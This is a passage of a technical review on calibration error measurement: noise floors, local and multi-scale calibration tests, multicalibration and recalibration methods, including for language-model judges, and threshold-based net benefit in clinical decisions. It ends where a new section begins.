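Suppose a model gives each of n people a probability p of illness, and p is correct. The share who turn out to be ill still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). This variation is roughly Gaussian unless n is very small, and the average size of a Gaussian deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap between the stated probability and the observed share is therefore

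expected gap ≈ √(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

The noise floor is the average error that a perfectly calibrated model appears to have. For a predicted probability of 0.8, it is 0.032 with 100 cases and 0.10 with 10.

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps, so it has a noise floor too. If N cases fall evenly into K cells, the floor is √(2p(1 − p)K / (πN)), which grows with the square root of K. The table uses a true rate of p = 0.8 in every cell.

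| Test cases | All cases together | 15 confidence bins | 15 bins in each of 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.055 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.017 |

With 1,000 cases, the finest division leaves about three cases per cell. The Gaussian approximation, which is rough at that size, gives 0.17, and an exact calculation gives 0.19. Either value would make a perfect model look badly calibrated.

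Noise raises the measured error of every method, but it raises a good method's error most, which makes methods harder to tell apart. Suppose the true rate is 0.8, and a perfect model states 0.8 while another always states 0.9. In bins of 100 cases, the expected gaps between stated probability and observed frequency are 0.032 for the perfect model and 0.100 for the other. In bins of 10, they are 0.097 and 0.121, so most of the difference between the models is lost.

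Small groups also tend to look the worst calibrated. At a true rate of 0.8, chance alone produces an expected gap of 0.064 in a group of 25, compared with 0.016 in a group of 400. If an analyst checks 20 groups of 50 people and reports only the worst, even a perfectly calibrated model will typically show a gap of about 0.12.

All these figures assume independent cases. If each person contributes m recordings, and the errors on two recordings from the same person have a correlation of ρ, then N recordings are worth only about

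N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twenty people with 100 recordings each provide 2,000 recordings, but a correlation of just 0.1 makes them worth 183. As with the 24-person atrial fibrillation test set, an analyst who bootstraps the difference between two methods should therefore draw people, not recordings. If the resulting interval includes zero, the ranking is in doubt.

### How to separate real errors from noise

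For a classifier, the noise floor can be found by simulation. The analyst keeps the model's confidence values and randomly marks each prediction as correct or incorrect, using its confidence as the probability that it is correct. The analyst then calculates the ECE with the same bins and groups. Repeating this a few thousand times shows what a calibrated model would score on this test set. If the real ECE is higher than 95% of the simulated values, chance is unlikely to explain it. When people contribute several recordings each, the simulation understates the noise because it draws each result independently.

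Another remedy is to subtract the noise. If f is the stated probability in a bin and a is the observed share, then

corrected squared gap = (a − f)² − a(1 − a)/(n − 1)

The last term is an unbiased estimate of the variance that chance adds. Suppose the stated probability is 0.8 and the event happens in 9 of 10 cases. The squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is 0.09/9 = 0.01, so the corrected value is zero and there is no evidence of error. The corrected value can be negative in a single bin. Analysts should keep negative values when they average over bins, because replacing them with zero would bring back the bias.

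Using fewer bins lowers the noise floor but can hide real errors. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2021) sets the number of bins to the square root of the number of cases. For 1,000 cases, this gives about 32 bins of 32 cases, and the noise floor at a rate of 0.8 is still 0.057.

They also propose smoothing, which replaces the bins with a continuous curve. It uses Bayes' rule:

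P(event | score) = P(event) × density of the score among events / density of the score among all cases

The analyst estimates both densities by spreading each case over nearby scores, much as the kernel of Luo and colleagues does over nearby inputs. Bootstrapping gives an uncertainty band around the curve. Smoothing reduces noise, but too much of it blurs real errors, as wide bins do.

Judging such estimators requires knowing the true ECE. Posocco and Bonnefoy approximated it by training four types of classifier on 45 synthetic datasets and measuring each trained classifier's ECE with 2,000 bins and two million further cases. Even then, a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.01 if the cases were spread evenly and the true rate was near 0.8, so this benchmark can't distinguish between models that are almost perfectly calibrated.

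A cumulative plot needs no bins. The analyst sorts the cases by stated probability and plots the running total of outcome minus stated probability. A steady climb means the probabilities in that range are too low, and a steady fall means they are too high. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) shows such a plot next to reliability diagrams of 32,768 synthetic cases. The diagrams use 16 or 64 bins, and by the formula above, each point is twice as noisy with 64.

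Testing many groups requires a further correction. If a model is calibrated in 20 separate groups and an analyst tests each one at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides this level by the number of tests, so here a group fails only if its p-value is below 0.0025. The table shows how many independent cases each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting an error, again at a true rate near 0.8.

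| Size of error | Testing one group | Testing 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 126 | 239 |
| 0.05 | 502 | 956 |
| 0.02 | 3,140 | 5,975 |

Correcting for testing 20 groups roughly doubles the number of cases needed, and detecting an error half as large quadruples it. These numbers assume that only one average is compared per group. Checking each level of confidence within a group would take about that many cases at every level.

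### Why ENCE depends on the number of bins

The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), which compares predicted and actual error sizes in regression, has a noise floor of its own. In a bin of k cases with Gaussian errors, the typical error size varies by chance with a relative standard deviation of about 1/√(2k). Multiplying by √(2/π) and dividing n cases into K bins gives

ENCE of a calibrated model ≈ √(K / (πn))

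Pernot's *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* shows this growth with the square root of the number of bins. In a simulation with 5,000 cases and 36 bins, a perfectly calibrated model had an ENCE of about 5%, close to the 4.8% given by the formula. For a badly calibrated model, ENCE hardly depends on the number of bins, because the real gaps are much larger than the noise.

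The effect also appears in real data. For the 13,885 molecules in Pernot's main example, ENCE follows 0.019 + 0.0064√K, where K is the number of bins, once K exceeds about 16. The same predictions therefore have an ENCE of about 0.045 with 16 bins and 0.083 with 100. The model's developers had reported an ENCE of about 0.05 with 15 bins and called it low.

Pernot suggests using the intercept of this line, 0.019, as an estimate of the real error. *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression* (2023) turns this into a test that a model passes if the 95% confidence interval for the intercept includes zero, and recommends at least 30 cases per bin. The molecule model fails, but only by about 2%. The test can't distinguish errors that appear only in narrow bins from noise, because both make ENCE rise with K.

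Simulation is less straightforward for regression than for classification, because a stated variance doesn't determine the shape of the errors. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, sets out the steps:

1. Choose a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Draw a random value from it for each case and multiply it by the stated uncertainty, which gives an artificial error.
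3. Calculate the statistic for the artificial errors, repeat about 10,000 times, and take the average as the reference value.
4. Check whether this value lies inside a bootstrapped 95% interval for the real statistic.

One recommendation is to calculate a statistic's reference value twice, once with a Gaussian distribution and once with a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, which produces more extreme errors. If the two values differ by more than their statistical uncertainty, the statistic is unsuitable for deciding whether a model is calibrated. ENCE fails this test because, in large bins, the t distribution raises its noise floor by a factor of about 1.6.

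Extreme errors also make confidence intervals unreliable. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, generated calibrated datasets of 5,000 cases and tested each with a 95% interval, so about 5% should have failed. When he used a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, more than 30% failed. By his thresholds, six of nine published chemistry and materials datasets have tails heavy enough to make comparing average squared errors with average variances questionable.

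Pernot recommends at least 100 cases per bin for intervals within bins. With that many, nominal 95% intervals actually have at least 90% coverage. Reaching 95% coverage with t-distributed errors takes about 1,000 cases per bin. At that bin size, even the large molecule dataset supports only 13 bins.

### When regression measures disagree

Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2025) judge ENCE more favourably in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration of Data-Driven Regression*. They tested 13 measures on ensembles of neural networks trained on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. On one dataset, the model appeared highly reliable under the proper scores but had the worst rating under measures based on coverage at several levels.

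Part of this conflict may not be real, because proper scores also depend on how predictable each dataset is. The disagreement over recalibration is more troubling because it concerns two versions of the same model. When four recalibration methods were applied to the models for the real datasets, in nearly every case at least one measure improved by more than 3% while another worsened by more than 3%. A developer could therefore make almost any recalibration method look successful by choosing the measure after seeing the results.

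Wibbeke and colleagues simulated predictions with correctly stated error sizes, then distorted them to see which measures reliably detected the change. In the hardest test, they multiplied the predictions by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the stated uncertainties by factors from 1.1 to 0.9, and repeated the experiment 100 times. ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) detected the distortions most reliably. Detection was poorest on the smallest datasets, some of which had fewer than 200 cases. Wibbeke and colleagues recommend at least 500 to 1,000 cases with about 10 bins, and describe their figure of 100 cases per bin as an educated guess.

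These findings are compatible with Pernot's. The experiment tested whether ENCE rises when predictions get worse, with Gaussian errors and a fixed number of bins. Pernot examined whether a particular value of ENCE shows that a model is calibrated, including when the errors have heavy tails. ENCE can be useful for comparing models on the same data with the same bins even if it is unsuitable as a pass-or-fail test of calibration. Wibbeke and colleagues saw no substantial change in the measures' behaviour between 7 and 15 bins, but by the square-root law, a calibrated model's ENCE would be about 46% higher with 15 bins than with 7.

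CWC has a noise problem of its own. It multiplies the average relative width of the intervals by

1 + exp(50 × (target coverage − actual coverage))

when coverage is below target, and by 1 otherwise. With 200 cases and a 95% target, chance alone often lowers a calibrated model's coverage to about 93.5%, which roughly triples its CWC. CWC also pools all the cases, so it can't detect errors that cancel between groups.

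The simulation may also be an unfair test of the proper scores. When Wibbeke and colleagues multiplied every prediction by 0.9, most of the proper scores improved, which they count as a mistake. But if the original forecasts had been the true distributions, no distortion could have improved a proper score on average. They created each prediction by adding noise to the true value, so shrinking the prediction may sometimes have brought it closer to the truth.

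### Testing many scales at once

A large region gives a precise answer about a vague location, and a small one gives a noisy answer about a specific location. Instead of choosing one size, Walker and Hanebeck, in *Multi-Scale Uncertainty Calibration Testing for Bayesian Neural Networks Using Ball Trees* (2024), combine several. Bayesian neural networks represent their weights as probability distributions, and the test can use any calibration measure. It has four steps:

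1. Put all the test inputs in one ball.
2. Split the cases in two along the feature with the widest spread and draw a ball around each half. Continue until no ball contains more than a chosen number of cases.
3. Measure calibration inside every ball, for example as the gap between the average squared error and the average stated variance.
4. For each of the smallest balls, average its result with those of all the larger balls that it came from, giving each a weight of 1 divided by its radius.

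In one illustration, three successive balls have radii of 0.73, 0.46 and 0.29 and errors of 0.17, 0.13 and 0.09. Their weighted average error is 0.12, which is closer to the smallest ball's error than the plain average is.

Walker and Hanebeck tested a network on a wavy surface with two inputs, using 3,000 test points and at most 40 per final ball. The training data had a hole in the middle and stopped short of the edges of the test region. The combined error was highest near the edges, where the predictions were furthest from the truth, and lower in the hole, where they were moderately wrong. With 30 points in a ball, chance alone produces an average gap of about 21% of the variance, so the method is better at detecting large errors like these than subtle ones. Walker and Hanebeck acknowledge that local testing needs more data than ordinary testing. In their second experiment, on classification,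 they used 75% of the data for testing.

A successor from 2025 by Walker, Reith-Braun and Hanebeck, in *Local Calibration Testing in Supervised Machine Learning Models Using Input Space Kernels*, can test any chosen input. It draws several spheres of different widths around that input and tests whether the average squared z-score in each is close to 1. The spheres share cases, so their p-values are correlated, which rules out many standard ways of combining them. The Cauchy combination test tolerates this correlation:

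T = Σ wₗ tan(π(½ − pₗ)), combined p = ½ − arctan(T)/π

Here pₗ is the p-value for sphere l, and the weights wₗ add up to 1. If three equally weighted spheres have p-values of 0.001, 0.2 and 0.6, the combined p-value is 0.003, so the combined value can be small even when only one scale gives strong evidence.

In a test with one input, the researchers trained networks in three ways on data with a gap in the middle. The method rejected all three as poorly calibrated near the ends of the test range, where there was also no training data. Two of the three were well calibrated inside the gap, so missing training data does not always lead to poor calibration.

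They checked 300 inputs at a significance level of 0.01 and describe no correction for multiple testing. A calibrated model would fail at about three of them by chance, and because neighbouring spheres overlap, these false alarms could cluster and look like a region where the model is miscalibrated. The spheres can also be nearly empty. In a second experiment with two input variables, the average sphere was 0.16 wide and 3,000 test points were spread over a square with sides of 5, so a sphere of that width contains only two or three points.

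Walker, Klaus and colleagues assess calibration near a chosen input without drawing regions in *Local Modified Cramér–von Mises Distance for Uncertainty Calibration Assessment in Regression* (2026). They treat the test data and the model's predictions as two joint distributions over inputs and outputs, blur both by a range of widths, and add up the squared differences near that input. On the same two-input problem, they compared this distance with the true error at all 3,000 test points.

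| Measure | Rank correlation with true error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| New distance, largest input width 0.5 | 0.734 | 0.717–0.750 |
| New distance, largest input width 0.25 | 0.846 | 0.836–0.856 |
| New distance, largest input width 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.898–0.911 |
| 2025 sphere method | 0.900 | 0.892–0.906 |

The new distance performs about as well as the sphere method at its best width, but clearly worse at its largest width. The researchers could identify the best width because they knew the true error, which is unknown for real data. Near the edge of the data, the distance falls towards zero even where predictions are bad, so Walker and colleagues add a penalty there.

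All these experiments use simulated data with one or two features. With more features, neighbourhoods quickly stop being local. If cases are spread evenly over ten features, a cube containing 1% of them covers 63% of each feature's range, and medical records often have far more than ten features.

### Why one person's probability cannot be checked

The smallest possible group is one person, whose single outcome gives no frequency to compare with the stated probability. An analyst therefore has to include other people and decide who counts as similar.

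*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) examines this decision using the example of Sam, who wants to know his risk of dying in the next 12 months. An insurer could look up the death rate among people of the same age, sex and smoking habits. Adding diet and exercise would give a different rate, and nothing in the data determines which list of features is right. Each added feature also reduces the number of people who match Sam, until only Sam is left, so there is little evidence about whether the rate would stabilize as the list grew.

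More data doesn't necessarily determine which cases count as similar. In another of Dawid's examples, a student, Karl, is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could reasonably be estimated from his own failure rate in other subjects or from other students' failure rate in statistics, and the two estimates usually differ.

If it rains every other day, a constant 50% forecast is calibrated overall but not on the odd-numbered days alone. Dawid considers a much stricter test, which checks calibration on every subset of days that someone could pick in advance using the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays after two wet days. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this test, their probabilities must converge as the number of days grows.

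This result comes close to defining a correct individual probability, but only for an endless sequence. A forecaster could change the probabilities for any finite number of days and still pass, so the result does not determine the probability for one particular day or person. The result also depends on the information the forecasters use. Dawid concludes that nobody should judge forecasts by how close they come to true individual risks, because in his view "there are no such things".

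He suggests deliberately using less information. One tool for predicting whether an offender will be violent again sorts people into nine categories. If the reoffending rate is around 20%, about 210 people per category, or 1,900 in total, are enough to detect an error of 0.10 after correcting for nine tests. Adding five yes-or-no features would create 288 categories and raise the total to about 97,000. The simpler forecast ignores real differences between people in the same category, but a court could check it with a realistic amount of data.

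## Which methods improve local reliability, and at what cost?

Methods that correct local errors can give different probabilities to cases with the same model score, which a correction based on the score alone cannot do. Some compare each new case with similar past ones, while others search a list of groups for errors and fix them one at a time. Both kinds have helped most when the original model was badly calibrated, but they need labelled data that could otherwise be used to train it.

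### Recalibrating from similar cases

LoRe, the local recalibration method of Luo and colleagues, resets a classifier's confidence to its accuracy on similar held-out cases:

1. Find the new case's confidence bin and take the held-out cases in the same bin.
2. Give each of these a weight k(x, xᵢ), which is larger the closer its features are to those of the new case.
3. Replace the confidence with the weighted share of these cases that the classifier got right.

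c′(x) = Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) × correctᵢ / Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The predicted class stays the same. In the atrial fibrillation example, the older patients' recordings with confidence 0.8 include 150 clean ones, with an accuracy of 0.90, and 100 distorted ones, with an accuracy of 0.65. Suppose the kernel gives a held-out recording a weight of 1 if it is the same type as the new one and 0.2 if not. A new distorted recording then gets a confidence of

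(100 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 150 × 0.90) / (100 + 0.2 × 150) = 0.71

and a new clean one gets 0.87. Both are closer to the truth than 0.8, but 0.71 is still too high because the clean recordings have some influence. A narrower kernel would reduce this influence and leave fewer cases to average. At the extreme, only the nearest recording counts, and the new confidence is 0 or 1. With a very wide kernel, LoRe becomes ordinary histogram binning and both types stay at 0.8.

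Luo and colleagues tested LoRe on ImageNet, photographs of faces (CelebA), statistics about US neighbourhoods, and criminal records (COMPAS). On the last three, they measured the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence bin of any sensitive group. LoRe had no access to the group labels. The table shows this gap for two of these tasks.

| Correction | Neighbourhood crime, grouped by largest racial group | Hair colour, grouped by hair type |
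|---|---|---|
| None | 0.588 | 0.407 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.521 | 0.532 |
| Histogram binning | 0.515 | 0.218 |
| Temperature scaling in each group | 0.423 | 0.673 |
| Histogram binning in each group | 0.542 | 0.260 |
| LoRe | 0.351 | 0.165 |

LoRe halved the worst gap on average across all the tasks. It even did better than corrections fitted separately to each group, probably because a small group has little data for fitting a correction, while LoRe can also use similar cases outside the group.

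Chance inflates all of these numbers. The neighbourhood test set has only 500 cases, so some bins within groups must be nearly empty. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, a bin of five cases with a true rate of 0.8 shows an average gap of about 0.13 between the predicted and observed rates. The comparison with isotonic regression, which the table omits, is also doubtful. Isotonic regression raised the expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.30 on both the neighbourhood and COMPAS data, which suggests that the researchers applied it incorrectly.

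LoRe made global calibration slightly worse on the face photographs, raising the ECE from 0.018 to 0.028 for hair colour and from 0.011 to 0.026 for hair type. Histogram binning raised it to 0.025 on both tasks, so most of the loss seems to come from binning rather than the use of neighbours. The Brier score improved on both tasks, while the log score became slightly worse. LoRe also improved global calibration when the original model was less well calibrated, reducing the ECE from 0.151 to 0.035 on the neighbourhood data and from 0.037 to 0.007 on ImageNet, where it had the lowest ECE of the six methods tested.

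The ECE was a very poor predictor of the worst group's error. Its correlation with that error ranged from −0.20 to 0.10 across the four tasks, while the correlation for the largest local calibration error ranged from 0.57 to 0.80.

### Searching for groups with errors

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to prevent a kind of discrimination that calibration by group allows. A lender could assign everyone in a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. The forecast would be calibrated for the community as a whole, but the lender would refuse loans to the community's most creditworthy members, who would have repaid them. Multicalibration therefore also requires calibration within subgroups, such as every group defined by a combination of four attributes.

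The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a list of groups, which may overlap, and a tolerance.
2. Round the stated probabilities to a limited number of levels.
3. Look for a group and level where the observed rate differs from the stated probability by more than the tolerance.
4. Shift the predictions for those cases to the observed rate.
5. Repeat until no such gap remains.

The corrections have to be repeated because groups overlap. Changing the predictions for women also changes those for older women, which can create a new calibration gap among older patients.

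Method A comes from the drug example, where half of the patients are carriers, with a true success rate of 0.90, and half are non-carriers, with a true success rate of 0.50.

| Stage | Carriers | Non-carriers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| After correcting carriers | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| After correcting non-carriers | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 |

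The first correction makes the ECE worse, because the carriers' error no longer cancels the non-carriers' error. But the Brier score improves at every step, and this is why the procedure must stop. Suppose the cases to be corrected make up a share m of the total, with a stated probability v and an observed rate u. Changing v to u lowers their average squared error by

E[(Y − v)²] − E[(Y − u)²] = (u − v)²

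so the overall Brier score falls by m(u − v)². For the carriers, this is 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.02. If the procedure corrects only gaps above 0.05 that affect at least 1% of cases, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025. The score started at 0.21 and cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most 8,400 corrections. The version that Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) use in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* always makes the correction with the largest m(u − v)² first, which tends to produce large improvements early.

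This calculation assumes that the observed rates are accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a bound on the number of cases needed, which is proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Here α is the tolerance and γ is the share of people in the smallest group. Increasing the number of groups from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the bound, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups.

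### When ordinary training is enough

Many models need no such correction. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on five tabular datasets and about 1,700 times on images and text. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset and measured calibration error in the worst group with a smoothed version of ECE. The table shows some of the results, including those for MEPS, a survey of medical spending.

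| Dataset and model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS, neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| MEPS, random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| MEPS, naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| Online comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall also tended to be well calibrated within groups. Multicalibration brought no statistically significant improvement for simple neural networks on most of these datasets, though it helped on HMDA, a dataset of mortgage applications. Multicalibration also helped models such as naive Bayes, whose probabilities are often far too extreme, but isotonic regression gave much of the same improvement and has no settings to tune.

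On images and text, the original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six cases. The largest reduction, from 0.07 to 0.02, was for a vision transformer that classified tissue images. Isotonic regression did better than the original algorithm for DistilBERT, a small language model, but achieved only a third of its improvement on product reviews.

The original algorithm's MEPS results are identical for all six types of model that Hansen and colleagues tested. Their search over settings included reserving all the training data for the correction, which would leave none for training the model. If the search selected that setting, the algorithm replaced the naive Bayes model rather than correcting it.

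In theory, ordinary training can be enough to make predictions locally reliable. If shifting the predictions for some simple group would lower the squared error, training that minimises this error should already have made the shift, provided the model is flexible enough. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this idea, but Hansen and colleagues caution that the proofs assume an idealised form of training.

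Simple corrections can make calibration worse. On US census data, *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports that isotonic regression lowered a model's multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032, while Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, raised it to 0.406. Platt scaling also raised the global calibration error from 0.035 to 0.383.

### Correcting with incomplete labels

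Multicalibration normally requires the true outcome for every held-out case, which may be expensive to obtain. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to manage with less. One of their settings has some confirmed positive cases and a separate sample with no labels. If π is the overall share of positive cases, the error for a group at a given level of stated probability is

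π × (share of positive cases that fall there) − (average over all cases of f, counting f as 0 elsewhere)

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and 30% of the confirmed patients fall in one cell, meaning one combination of group and score level. Then 3% of all patients are ill and in that cell. If the cell contains 10% of all patients, with an average stated probability of 0.2, the stated probabilities imply a figure of only 2%. The difference, 1% of all patients, is a tenth of the cell, so the average stated probability is 0.10 too low. This method depends on knowing π, the share of patients who have the disease. If π were really 6.7%, the average stated probability would need no correction.

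Their algorithm shifts predictions in small steps, and they prove that, given enough data, it probably stops within 4D/ε² steps. D is the average squared distance between the initial predictions and the true probabilities, and ε is the tolerance. With D = 0.04 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 64 steps. The tolerance applies to the gap multiplied by the group's share of all patients, so at ε = 0.05 a group with less than 5% of patients would always pass, however wrong its predictions were.

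Futami and Ishida tested the method on four tabular datasets with six types of model, and on larger models for images and text. Error estimates from incomplete labels mostly agreed with those from full labels. On images and text, Platt scaling did especially well on ECE, while their algorithm was competitive on multicalibration error. Models trained with full labels often had little error to remove, and correction did not always help them, which agrees with Hansen and colleagues' results.

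### Language models' answers and judgments

The choice of groups can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Fedorova and colleagues predicted whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small language model, were correct, and corrected these predictions by topic. Among computer-security answers with a corrected confidence of 70% to 80%, confidence averaged 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, so the predictions looked well calibrated. But of the answers in this group whose written reasoning included several plausible options, 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest.

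Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Another language model labelled each piece of reasoning. The table shows Brier scores on new questions from four benchmarks.

| Groups used in the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only score bins | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
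| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% and left calibration within topics about the same. On three of the four benchmarks, reasoning groups alone did better than topics alone. They also gave better calibration within topics than score bins did, even without topic labels, because signs of uncertainty in the reasoning predicted similar errors across topics.

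Developers also use language models as judges that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. A judge may favour the answer in a certain position, the longer answer, or an answer from its own family of models. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as miscalibration within a group. Its method, CaLLM, applies the algorithm from *MCGrad* (2025) to the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of the two answers. The algorithm finds groups automatically.

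Across five datasets, CaLLM reduced the median error by about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best reductions from other bias corrections were 36%, 22% and 31%. Specifying which groups to check reduced the length error by a further 32% on average. The judge's accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points. Part of that gain may come from the human preferences that CaLLM learns from, but CaLLM also had lower bias than score-only corrections that used human preferences.

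The paper found no strong evidence of remaining miscalibration in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias. The test is lenient because it counts only p-values below 0.00001 as strong evidence. On the smallest dataset, which has 709 comparisons, a remaining position error of 13.4% passed the test.

### Separate error models in regression

In regression, a local correction can estimate a separate error distribution for each kind of case. *CondUQ* (Wang, Wang and Zhan, 2026) trains a small network to sort cases into quality levels using any observable features, such as a GPS satellite's height above the horizon and its signal strength. The training favours levels within which the errors look Gaussian. The method then fits an error distribution to held-out cases at each level and assigns each new case the distribution for its level.

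A single Gaussian overstated the typical GPS error caused by reflected signals at four of the six levels and understated it at the other two. For a system that estimates camera rotation between two images, the standard deviation ranged from 0.16 to 5.62 degrees across 12 levels. For a model that predicts how a pushed object will move, the standard deviation of the object's predicted orientation after five steps ranged from 6 to 99 degrees.

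The errors were still not Gaussian at the hardest level of the object-movement experiment, so the method may be least reliable where errors are largest. Wang and colleagues compared it mainly with a single Gaussian for all cases, a weak baseline when error sizes vary this much. They also split the data at random, so GPS readings taken seconds apart can be divided between the training and calibration data. The results may therefore be too optimistic for new places or scenes.

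### Which costs have appeared in practice

Holding back training data to correct a model can reduce its accuracy. When Hansen and colleagues corrected a neural network on the mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest when they reserved 40% of the training data for the correction. Accuracy was highest when they reserved only 10%, and the choice made a difference of about 2%. CondUQ avoids this trade-off only because it has so much data. Its GPS experiment had about 300,000 held-out readings for six levels, and few medical datasets are that large.

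Fitting a temperature to each group in the hair-colour experiment also led to overfitting, raising the worst gap from 0.407 to 0.673. Hansen and colleagues found multicalibration algorithms very sensitive to their settings and had to try many combinations to avoid overfitting. The risk is greatest when there are many small groups. With 20 groups of 50 people, chance alone typically pushes at least one group's gap past a tolerance of 0.10, and the algorithm then replaces correct probabilities with wrong ones. Each correction also changes which cases share a stated probability, and therefore which gaps the algorithm checks next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this by adding noise to the observed rates, which limits the influence of any single case.

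LoRe's results depend on the similarity measure. On the COMPAS data, its worst gap was 0.215 with one way of compressing the features and 0.300 with another. Bias against a group that nobody has listed and that the features do not reveal is a greater worry. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* proves that a model can pass every check on the available features and still be biased against such a group. This bias is hard to observe because measuring it requires the missing labels.

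An algorithm also cannot ensure calibration on every possible group. Hansen and colleagues point out that the cases a model gets wrong always form a group on which it is miscalibrated, but nobody can identify those cases in advance.

A serious loss of global calibration is still mostly hypothetical. The increases in global calibration error on the face photographs were small, and multicalibration lowered the overall ECE from 0.022 to 0.019 for the neural network on MEPS and from 0.021 to 0.013 for DistilBERT. Developers can reduce the risk by including the whole population as one of the groups.

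There is also little evidence of lost sharpness, though these studies did not measure it separately. A good local correction usually makes probabilities sharper, for example by splitting 0.8 into 0.71 and 0.87. Rounding could make them less sharp by merging different scores, and *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) describes the repeated rounding as one obstacle to making these algorithms useful.

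Local corrections may also fail on new kinds of data, as the score-only corrections did for new blood-pressure patients. Fedorova and colleagues found that each of their predictors worked best on the benchmark used to correct it, although those that used reasoning groups transferred well to the other benchmarks.

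## Which scale should decide when the stakes are high?

A calibration error harms a patient only if it changes a decision. The same local error can be harmful at one treatment threshold and harmless at another, so choosing a scale has to start with the treatment decision.

### From a threshold to a net benefit

Suppose a treatment brings a benefit B to each patient it helps and a cost C to each patient it does not help. If it helps with probability t, the expected benefit is tB and the expected cost is (1 − t)C. A doctor who treats only patients at or above a threshold t must regard the two as equal at that point, so

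C / B = t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 0.6, one needless treatment costs 1.5 times the benefit of one needed treatment. Net benefit uses this exchange rate to score a treatment policy:

net benefit = (needed treatments − t / (1 − t) × needless treatments) / number of patients

In the earlier example, a drug works for 90% of the carriers of a gene variant and 50% of an equal number of non-carriers. Method A gives everyone a 0.70 probability of benefit, while method B gives carriers 0.85 and non-carriers 0.45. A doctor who relies on A treats all 100 patients. The drug helps 70 of them and fails for 30, so the net benefit is (70 − 1.5 × 30) / 100 = 0.25. A doctor who relies on B treats only the 50 carriers. The drug helps 45 of them and fails for 5, so the net benefit is (45 − 1.5 × 5) / 100 = 0.375.

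A has the better expected calibration error (ECE), 0 compared with 0.05. But choosing A would result in the equivalent of 12.5 fewer successful treatments per 100 of these patients.

Other thresholds give different results:

| Threshold | Treated with A | Treated with B | Net benefit, A | Net benefit, B | Net benefit, true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Everyone | Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
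| 0.48 | Everyone | Carriers | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 | Everyone | Carriers | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.80 | Nobody | Carriers | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At a threshold of 0.40, A's errors of 0.20 in each group don't change any decisions, because everyone's true and stated probabilities are above the threshold. At 0.48, A is the better method. B gives non-carriers 0.45 when their true probability is 0.50, and this small error puts them on the wrong side of the threshold, whereas A keeps them on the correct side despite its much larger error.

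When a stated probability falls on the wrong side of the threshold, the loss for each patient with true probability q is

|q − t| / (1 − t)

For a non-carrier at a threshold of 0.6, this is 0.25. Non-carriers are half of the patients, so they contribute 0.125 to the average, which is the whole difference between the methods. Under the same formula, a wrong decision does little harm when the true probability is close to the threshold.

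### Calibration at the threshold

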